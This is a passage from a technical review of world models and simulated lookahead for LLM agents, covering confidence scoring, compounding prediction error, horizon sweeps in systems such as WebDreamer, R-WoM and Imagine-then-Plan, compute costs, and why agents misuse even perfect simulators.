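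An average over tokens can hide uncertainty about the one fact that matters. Suppose a predicted page has 100 tokens. The model gives 99 of them a probability of 0.99, but for the token that reports the billing job's status, it gives "succeeded" and "failed" a probability of 0.5 each. The score is 0.983, compared with 0.990 if that token also had a probability of 0.99, so almost any threshold would accept both predictions or reject both.

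*MLE-World* (2026) avoids this problem by putting the outcome first in the model's output. The model predicts what will happen when someone runs a machine-learning program, and its first output token indicates either a clean run or a type of error. The probability of that token is the confidence score. On programs outside the training data, all parts of the prediction matched the real run more often when this score was higher. An office agent's model could likewise begin each prediction by indicating whether the billing job can still read its files, but someone would have to know in advance to ask about it.

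Both systems tested confidence one step at a time. Over several steps, confidence in the latest prediction can be misleading, because each prediction is made as if the earlier ones were correct. Suppose the model's confidence that the billing files are still in place is only 60% at the third step, but it writes that they are. Its confidence at every later step may then be 99%. Multiplying the confidence scores of all six steps gives 57%, which reflects the uncertainty at the third step, while the sixth score alone does not.

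A product of scores still fails when the model assigns high confidence to wrong predictions. *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (2026) describes this problem in models that predict compressed internal states instead of text. Uncertainty estimates taken from the prediction itself stayed low even for things the model had never encountered. The proposed model learns from experience to estimate the uncertainty of each predicted state, and this uncertainty accumulates along the rollout. It detected drifting rollouts before the agent made a decision, while estimates from earlier methods barely changed or moved in the wrong direction. Language models may need similar training, but this result doesn't show that it would work for them.

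Generating several futures and comparing them has other drawbacks. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the futures may differ either because the model is unsure about the present or because the environment is random. A small sample can also miss an unlikely disaster. The paper instead proposes a model that reports its uncertainty about the current state directly, so that the agent can check that state before acting.

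Selecting among rollouts can also make a good confidence score unreliable. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) notes that developers usually measure uncertainty on data like the training data, while a planner selects for states that the model rates as useful. A score that is right for the average rollout may therefore be too high for the selected rollout. The survey recommends confidence estimates that depend on the action and the horizon, and a fixed response to low confidence, such as a shorter rollout or a safe stop.

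Results from Zhu and colleagues suggest that confidence alone is a weak filter. They tested several ways of using a world model's predictions on three tool-calling benchmarks. The table shows the average percentage of tasks that two agents completed.

| When the agent follows the world model | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 63.5 | 74.0 |
| Always | 50.8 | 50.7 |
| When a confidence test passes | 68.7 | 72.5 |
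| When a consistency test passes | 80.1 | 81.0 |
| When Dual-Frontier approves | 91.6 | 92.0 |

Following the world model every time was worse than ignoring it. The confidence test slightly helped one agent and slightly hurt the other. On one of the three benchmarks, BFCL v4, both agents completed about 35% of tasks with the confidence test, compared with 69% and 76% without a world model. Dual-Frontier did best, but its advantage comes partly from collecting further evidence about promising actions that it can't yet approve.

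An outside check on the predicted state can catch errors that the model's confidence does not reveal. Trace2Env, the system in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, keeps a record of the current state separate from the conversation. When an agent deletes a file, for example, the model proposes a change to the record, and a program accepts the change only if it fits the known rules and constraints. A later attempt to open the file should then produce an error, even if the deletion produced no message. In ALFWorld and SciWorld, actions chosen inside this system remained valid on replay more often than actions chosen inside an ordinary prompted model. The check can still miss a dependency that never appeared in the recorded runs, because it depends on the rules.

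### Imagined episodes as training data

A rollout that is too unreliable to act on can still help train an agent. In *From Word to World*, agents trained on 1,000 successful episodes generated by the world model did about as well on SciWorld as agents trained on 1,000 real ones. Combining the two sets gave better results than either alone.

The Diplomacy study found a similar benefit, with limits. Ni, Liu and colleagues trained small language models to copy the agent's orders from successful games, then tested the models from 200 starting boards.

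| Training games | Success in the real game |
|---|---|
| 1,000 real | 47.5% |
| 1,000 imagined | 43.0% |
| 1,000 real and 1,000 imagined | 53.5% |
| 2,000 real | 54.0% |
| 2,000 imagined | 47.5% |

With 200 test games, differences of a few points could be chance. But adding imagined games to real ones seems to have helped almost as much as adding more real games. The world model predicted success in 72.5% of its own games, compared with 62.9% in the real game, so some of the successes in the training data would probably have been failures in the real game. The orders in those games still came from DipNet, a competent player, and were often worth copying even when the predicted result was wrong.

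Reinforcement learning inside a language model carries more risk, because the agent's behaviour changes in response to the model's errors. In their survey of text world models, Li and colleagues describe Simia-RL, a system whose agents did better on a set of office tasks when trained in simulation than when trained in the real environment. They suggest that the simulated responses were more consistent and easier to explore. They also describe "hallucination drift", in which an agent explores states absent from the simulator's training data and the responses stop matching any real environment. One remedy is to store the simulated world in a database, so that every tool call reads or changes an actual record.

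## Language agents tested with longer and shorter lookahead

If compounding error limits lookahead, an agent's success should rise over the first few simulated steps and then fall. In experiments with language agents, success does tend to peak between one and three steps. A lower score at a longer horizon doesn't prove that prediction errors caused it, because the agent may also propose impossible actions inside the rollout or misread a correct one.

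Many of these agents look only one step or a few ahead, which Li and colleagues call "shallow lookahead" in their survey.

### WebDreamer at one, two and three steps

Gu and colleagues tested WebDreamer at three horizons on 100 tasks from Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark that uses live websites. GPT-4o served as the world model. A plain agent, which acts without simulating anything, completed 26% of the tasks, while WebDreamer with a horizon of one completed 37%. With horizons of two and three, WebDreamer still beat the plain agent, but by a smaller margin.

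The longer horizons therefore score between 26% and 37%, fewer than 11 tasks below the one-step score. With 100 tasks and a success rate of about a third, each score has a standard error of nearly 5 points, so the decline is plausible but not well established.

Gu and colleagues mainly blame the module that invents the later actions. It tends to propose whatever would advance the task, even if the predicted page has no button for it. Every rollout then seems on track, and the scores don't separate good first actions from bad ones. For the office agent, the rollouts for deleting the folder and for archiving it would both end with the agent sending the invoices. They also mention error accumulation, but an invented action can spoil a rollout even if the model predicts every page correctly.

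Looking one step ahead did help. In a test on shopping tasks from another benchmark, VisualWebArena, the scorer ranked the candidate actions directly, without simulation. This improved only slightly on the plain agent, and much less than WebDreamer did.

### What R-WoM's probes measure

*R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) first tested in three ways whether language models can serve as world models for computer use. In the first test, the model saw a web page and an action and had to pick the real next page from two similar candidates. In the second, it had to pick the more promising of two sequences of pages. In the third, it wrote a complete procedure for a task, and a language model judged whether the procedure matched the software's documentation. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

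| Test | Samples | Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise the next state | 100 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 86.0 |
| Recognise progress | 98 | 83.7 | 85.7 | 86.7 |
| Write a whole procedure | 40 | 50.0 | 55.0 | 65.0 |
| Write a whole procedure with a tutorial | 40 | 90.0 | 85.0 | 95.0 |

The scores don't quite support Mei and colleagues' conclusion that the models understand immediate changes but deteriorate sharply over long horizons. Guessing would earn 50% on the first two tests, whereas one wrong step is enough to fail a whole procedure. A model with an independent 93% chance of getting each step right would write 65% of six-step procedures correctly, without becoming less accurate at later steps. The tests also don't measure compounding error, because none of them feeds a predicted state back into the model.

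The improvement with tutorials is too large to be chance, even with 40 samples. It is partly a result of the scoring method, because the judge checks details such as button names and step order against documentation, and a tutorial supplies many of those details. Still, the improvement suggests that the models mostly lacked knowledge of the particular software. For the office agent, one page of the billing system's manual might supply the missing fact.

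### Depth with and without tutorials

R-WoM (retrieval-augmented world model) searches more than 30,000 passages from manuals and how-to guides and puts the five most relevant into the world model's prompt. The model simulates each candidate action and ranks the rollouts against each other.

Mei and colleagues tested it on 87 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop software, and 113 from WebArena, a set of test websites. Tutorials existed for all of these tasks. The table shows the average percentage of tasks completed over three runs, along with the spread. The "tutorials only" agent reads the passages but simulates nothing.

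| Benchmark | Model | Plain agent | Tutorials only | WebDreamer | R-WoM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | 26.4 ± 2.3 | 30.8 ± 1.1 | 28.4 ± 2.0 | 37.5 ± 2.3 |
| OSWorld | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.4 ± 2.3 | 22.2 ± 0.9 | 23.5 ± 2.1 | 26.0 ± 0.4 |
| OSWorld | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28.5 ± 2.3 | 27.8 ± 0.8 | 31.2 ± 2.9 | 38.5 ± 1.9 |
| WebArena | Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | 21.8 ± 0.4 | 22.4 ± 0.4 | 24.5 ± 0.8 | 28.5 ± 0.4 |
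| WebArena | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 27.7 ± 0.4 | 30.7 ± 0.4 | 29.8 ± 0.4 | 33.2 ± 0.0 |
| WebArena | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28.9 ± 0.4 | 32.8 ± 0.7 | 31.9 ± 0.0 | 34.6 ± 1.1 |

Lookahead without tutorials added 1 to 3 points, while R-WoM added 4 to 11. On OSWorld, the Claude models gained nothing from tutorials alone, so the tutorials seem to have helped there by improving the rollouts or their ranking. On WebArena, reading the tutorials without lookahead gave the Claude models more than half of R-WoM's gain.

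Mei and colleagues then varied the horizon from one to four steps. WebDreamer improved up to about two steps and then declined, while R-WoM improved up to about three before declining. Mei and colleagues attribute WebDreamer's earlier decline to compounding prediction errors and conclude that tutorials make longer rollouts more stable.

The exact positions of these peaks are uncertain. One task counts for 1.1 points on OSWorld and 0.9 on WebArena. On OSWorld, WebDreamer's score varied by 2 to 3 points between runs, as much as its average gain over the plain agent, so a difference of two or three tasks between horizons could easily be chance. WebArena scores differed by no more than about a point between runs, so a small difference may be repeatable on the same tasks. But with 113 tasks and a success rate near 30%, the standard error from the choice of tasks alone is about 4 points. R-WoM's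 leads over WebDreamer on OSWorld, 9 points with Qwen and 7 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are much larger than the variation between runs.

Besides their tutorials, the two systems differ in how they generate and grade rollouts. WebDreamer builds a rollout recursively, one call at a time, while R-WoM's model writes the whole rollout in one call and may stop before the limit. WebDreamer grades each rollout separately, while R-WoM ranks them together. When Mei and colleagues gave R-WoM WebDreamer's grading scheme, its OSWorld score fell by 2.4 to 2.9 points. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that drop is about as large as R-WoM's whole lead over WebDreamer. The sweep therefore can't show that tutorials alone moved the peak from two steps to three.

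In a further test on OSWorld tasks without published tutorials, a language model wrote about 1,300 tutorials from 2,000 recorded computer sessions. R-WoM beat the plain agent by 3.5 points with each of three Claude models. WebDreamer scored 1.4 points below the plain agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4, and 0.5 points above it with Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, all four methods score exactly 3.57 points higher with Claude Sonnet 4 than with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which would be very unlikely in separate runs, so WebDreamer's two negative results may not be independent evidence. On the tasks with published tutorials, WebDreamer beat the plain agent by 1.4 points with Claude Sonnet 4 and 3.0 points with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

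An agent can also collect the missing knowledge itself. *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* (Holt, Pouplin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model writes down short facts after each attempt at a task, such as the position of a hole in the ice. The system keeps a fact only if knowing it would have improved the world model's predictions during that attempt. In the paper's ablations, most of the agent's improvement came from these facts, and the results suggest that extra search is most useful when it can use them.

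### An agent that chooses its own horizon

Control researchers already end rollouts early where a learned model is uncertain. In *Imagine-then-Plan*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead train a language agent to choose its horizon, which can be zero, before every action. The agent reads one imagined continuation of its own behaviour and reflects on it before deciding what to do. It doesn't compare rollouts of several candidate actions.

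The training starts from recordings of experts, which show the right action at each point but not how far to look ahead. To fill that gap, the program prepares rollouts of every length from zero to a maximum and checks how probable each one makes the expert's action. For a state $s$, an expert action $a^*$ and a rollout $\hat\tau^{(k)}$ of $k$ steps, it picks the $k$ with the highest value of

$$\log p(a^*\mid s,\hat\tau^{(k)})-\lambda k.$$

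Here $p$ is the probability that the agent assigns to the expert's action after reading the rollout, and $\lambda$ is a penalty for each simulated step. The paper sets $\lambda$ to 0.2, so an extra step is worthwhile only if it makes the expert's action at least 22% more probable.

Suppose an expert in the office agent's position would open the billing job's settings file. The agent gives that action a probability of 30% without a rollout, 45% after one simulated step, 60% after two and 65% after three. The scores are −1.20, −1.00, −0.91 and −1.03, so the program labels this state with a horizon of two. The third step raises the probability, but not by enough to offset the penalty for the extra step.

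The agent then learns to imitate the experts, while a small extra layer learns to predict the labels. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, the agent picks both a horizon and an action at each step. It receives the task's reward minus 0.2 for every simulated step and 0.01 for every real one. The penalty for simulation is large enough that five simulated steps would cancel a success reward of 1.

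On ALFWorld, Liu and colleagues' full method completed 88.6% of tasks with Qwen3-8B, but only 71.4% without the final stage. Ordinary imitation of the experts, with no lookahead, reached 70.7%, so the labels alone added very little. This may be because the rollouts used to produce the labels follow the expert's recorded actions, while in use the agent has to imagine its own. But the final stage also trains the agent's choice of real actions, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from choosing better horizons.

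### Fixed, random and chosen horizons

When Liu and colleagues fixed the horizon on ALFWorld, success peaked at three steps out of a maximum of five. They also extracted individual facts from the predicted states, compared them with the true ones, and found that accuracy fell as the horizon grew. This pattern matches the tradeoff that the mathematics predicts. Few other studies measure a language agent's prediction accuracy and its success over the same range of horizons. But the results don't isolate the cause, because a longer rollout also gives a small model more text to interpret, which might lower success even if every word were true.

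The agent succeeded more often and used fewer tokens when it chose how far to look ahead than when the horizon was fixed. It also did better than a version that chose horizons at random, so the benefit doesn't come simply from varying them. The agent looked further ahead in ScienceWorld, where tasks take about 15 steps on average, than in ALFWorld, where they take about 8.

Some of the benefit of any lookahead could come from the extra computation. To check this, Liu and colleagues gave agents without a world model a similar computing budget to spend on revising their answers or generating several actions and selecting one. The best of these agents reached 36.4% on ALFWorld without training and 78.1% with it, compared with 41.4% and 88.6% for Imagine-then-Plan. On 140 tasks, the gap is 7 tasks without training, which could well be chance, and about 15 with training, which probably isn't.

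### What deeper lookahead costs

In the trained version of Imagine-then-Plan, each simulated step takes two model calls, one to propose an action and one to predict its result, so a five-step rollout adds ten calls before a single real action. The median real step took 14.2 seconds, including 7.8 seconds of simulation, and 1% of steps took more than 44 seconds. The trained agent reduced this overhead by choosing how far ahead to look. Liu and colleagues report that it used 21% of the extra tokens required to always look five steps ahead. The untrained version generates all the steps in one world-model call, so a longer horizon adds text but no calls.

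Comparing several actions multiplies the cost. If WebDreamer simulates $m$ candidate actions with $n$ rollouts each, a horizon of $H$ needs

$$mn(2H-1)$$

calls to predict pages and propose later actions. With three candidates and two rollouts each, that is 6 calls at a horizon of one and 30 at a horizon of three, before any scoring. If the agent also considers alternatives at every simulated step, the cost grows exponentially. Holt and colleagues mention settings of four actions per state and a depth of three, which can require 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 simulated transitions for one decision.

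Even one step of lookahead takes much more time and many more input tokens than none. On VisualWebArena, WebDreamer took about 180 to 230 seconds per task, two to three times as long as the plain agent. A tree search that tried out actions on the websites themselves took 750 to 970 seconds. In Mei's OSWorld tests, WebDreamer used about seven times as many input tokens as the plain agent, and R-WoM used 2.3 times as many.

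Simulating less often may reduce computation more than simulating fewer steps. In a version of R-WoM that simulates less often, the agent proposes several actions only when it is stuck or an earlier action has failed, and the program skips the simulation if the proposals are effectively the same. These rules removed 80% to 84% of the calls to the world model. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, this version completed 66.4% of the OSWorld tasks, compared with 67.8% for full R-WoM and 59.1% for the plain agent, and used only 9% more input tokens than the plain agent. The risk is that the program won't simulate a mistake the agent is confident about. An office agent confident about deleting the folder would propose only that action, so the program would never simulate it.

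### Agents with a perfect simulator

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) present the main challenge to blaming compounding error in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*. They gave agents a simulator that made no errors, so there were none to compound. Whenever an agent asked for a simulation, the program copied the current state of the environment and ran the proposed actions in the copy under the same rules.

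The agents worked from images on four kinds of task. In FrozenLake they had to cross ice without falling into a hole, and in Sokoban they had to push boxes onto target squares. The other two tasks were finding an object in a 3D building and moving objects with a robot arm. Mistakes in FrozenLake and Sokoban can be irreversible, since a fall ends the game and a box pushed against the wrong wall may be stuck for good.

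Nine models were each tested under three conditions. In the baseline condition, the agent was not told about the simulator. With optional access, it could simulate its next actions or carry them out. With forced use, it was instructed to simulate before every real action. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over the four kinds of task. The last column shows how often agents with optional access used the simulator.

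| Model | No simulator | Optional | Forced | Tasks with a simulation when optional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 22 | 4 | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 40 | 36 | 30 | 18% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41 | 43 | 16 | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 47 | 48 | 38 | 21% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 35 | 27 | 23 | 100% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 42 | 38 | 27 | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20 | 20 | 8 | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40 | 34 | 24 | 53% |
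| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37 | 33 | 24 | 22% |

With optional access, six models did worse, one scored the same and the two GPT-5 models gained 1 or 2 points. Forced use lowered every score. Perfect foresight helped most when mistakes were irreversible and the agent was strong. With it, GPT-5's success on FrozenLake rose from 77% to 89% when access was optional and to 91% when use was forced. Its success on Sokoban rose from 6% to 14% with optional access but stayed at 6% with forced use.

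Some of the decline probably has causes other than foresight. The agents with optional access had a different prompt, which explained the simulator, and this alone may have changed their behaviour. Qwen2.5-VL-72B used the simulator in only one of 300 navigation tasks, yet its result changed in 93 of them, improving in 46 and worsening in 47. When an agent rarely simulates, its score is weak evidence about the effect of simulation. Llama-4-Maverick provides better evidence because it simulated in almost every task. Across all four kinds of task, it did worse with the simulator on 134 tasks and better on 79.

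The limit of 15 turns per task is another difficulty, because in Qian and colleagues' algorithm a simulation uses up a turn just as a real move does. Without the simulator, Llama-4-Maverick used an average of 12.7 turns on each navigation task. With optional access it used 13.8, but 5.7 of those were simulations, leaving about eight for real moves. Under forced use, GPT-4o-mini spent about 12 of its 14 turns on simulations, so its 4% success rate may mostly reflect a lack of turns for real moves. Qian and colleagues argue that the number of steps was not a main cause of the differences, but their averages for forced use suggest otherwise. A version in which simulations took time but did not use up turns would be a fairer test of lookahead.

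Even with these reservations, the experiment shows that accurate predictions are not enough to improve an agent's choices. Compounding error could still matter, since an agent that uses rollouts well needs them to be right. Qian and colleagues also did not compare horizons, as each simulation covered up to three actions. The sweeps of Gu, Mei and Liu would be well worth repeating with an exact copy of the environment, because if success still peaked at two or three steps, prediction error could not be the reason. Jiang's tree-search experiments, where an intermediate depth was best despite an accurate simulator, suggest that such a peak is possible.

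### How agents misused correct simulations

Qian and colleagues first examined 60 cases by hand to find out what went wrong. GPT-4o then compared each agent's attempts with and without the simulator and labelled the main reason for the difference. Its labels matched the human ones in 82% of the 60 cases. Simulations mainly helped agents plan and understand the current state. When simulations hurt performance, agents often repeated the same actions or kept revising their plans without making progress, and some misread what the simulation showed.

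Agents that simulated more succeeded less often. Qian and colleagues interpret this as a sign that agents simulate again instead of using what they have already seen. But difficult tasks would produce the same correlation, because a struggling agent has more reason to simulate.

They also found that agents, especially when answering questions about images, tended to use a simulation to confirm one idea instead of comparing several. For example, an office agent with a perfect copy of the shared drive might delete the folder in the copy, see 40 gigabytes of free space and take that as proof that the plan works, without running the billing job there.

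WebDreamer and R-WoM leave fewer decisions to the agent. When the agent proposes several actions, a program simulates them, and a separate call to a language model scores or ranks the results. The checkout test on WebShop, in which all seven agents improved, also made simulation a fixed part of the procedure. How much is left to the agent may explain why lookahead can help with an imperfect world model and fail with a perfect one. Qian and colleagues recommend simulating several possibilities and comparing them, and training agents with rewards for useful simulations. The last training stage of Imagine-then-Plan is close to this kind of training, because the agent uses its own results to learn when a rollout is useful.

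### Results with newer models

The depth sweeps by Gu, Mei and Liu all tested models from 2024 and 2025 on benchmarks rather than everyday work. Zhang and colleagues provide results for Gemma 4, a 2026 model, using WorldEvolver and its confidence filter. They tested two agent designs and counted the tasks each solved on the first attempt. In ScienceWorld, both designs did better with the predictions than without them. In ALFWorld, one did equally well with the predictions and the other did worse. They suggest that predictions are of limited use when the relevant events are too rare for the world model to learn from.

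This comparison varies whether the agent sees a prediction, not how far ahead it looks. In Atari games, *Mind-Studio* gives the same planner several-step previews from different world models, so only the source of the previews changes. Neither design shows whether the best horizon has changed since the earlier sweeps. Newer models could make it longer or shorter, depending on whether their predictions or their judgement of the final predicted state improved more.
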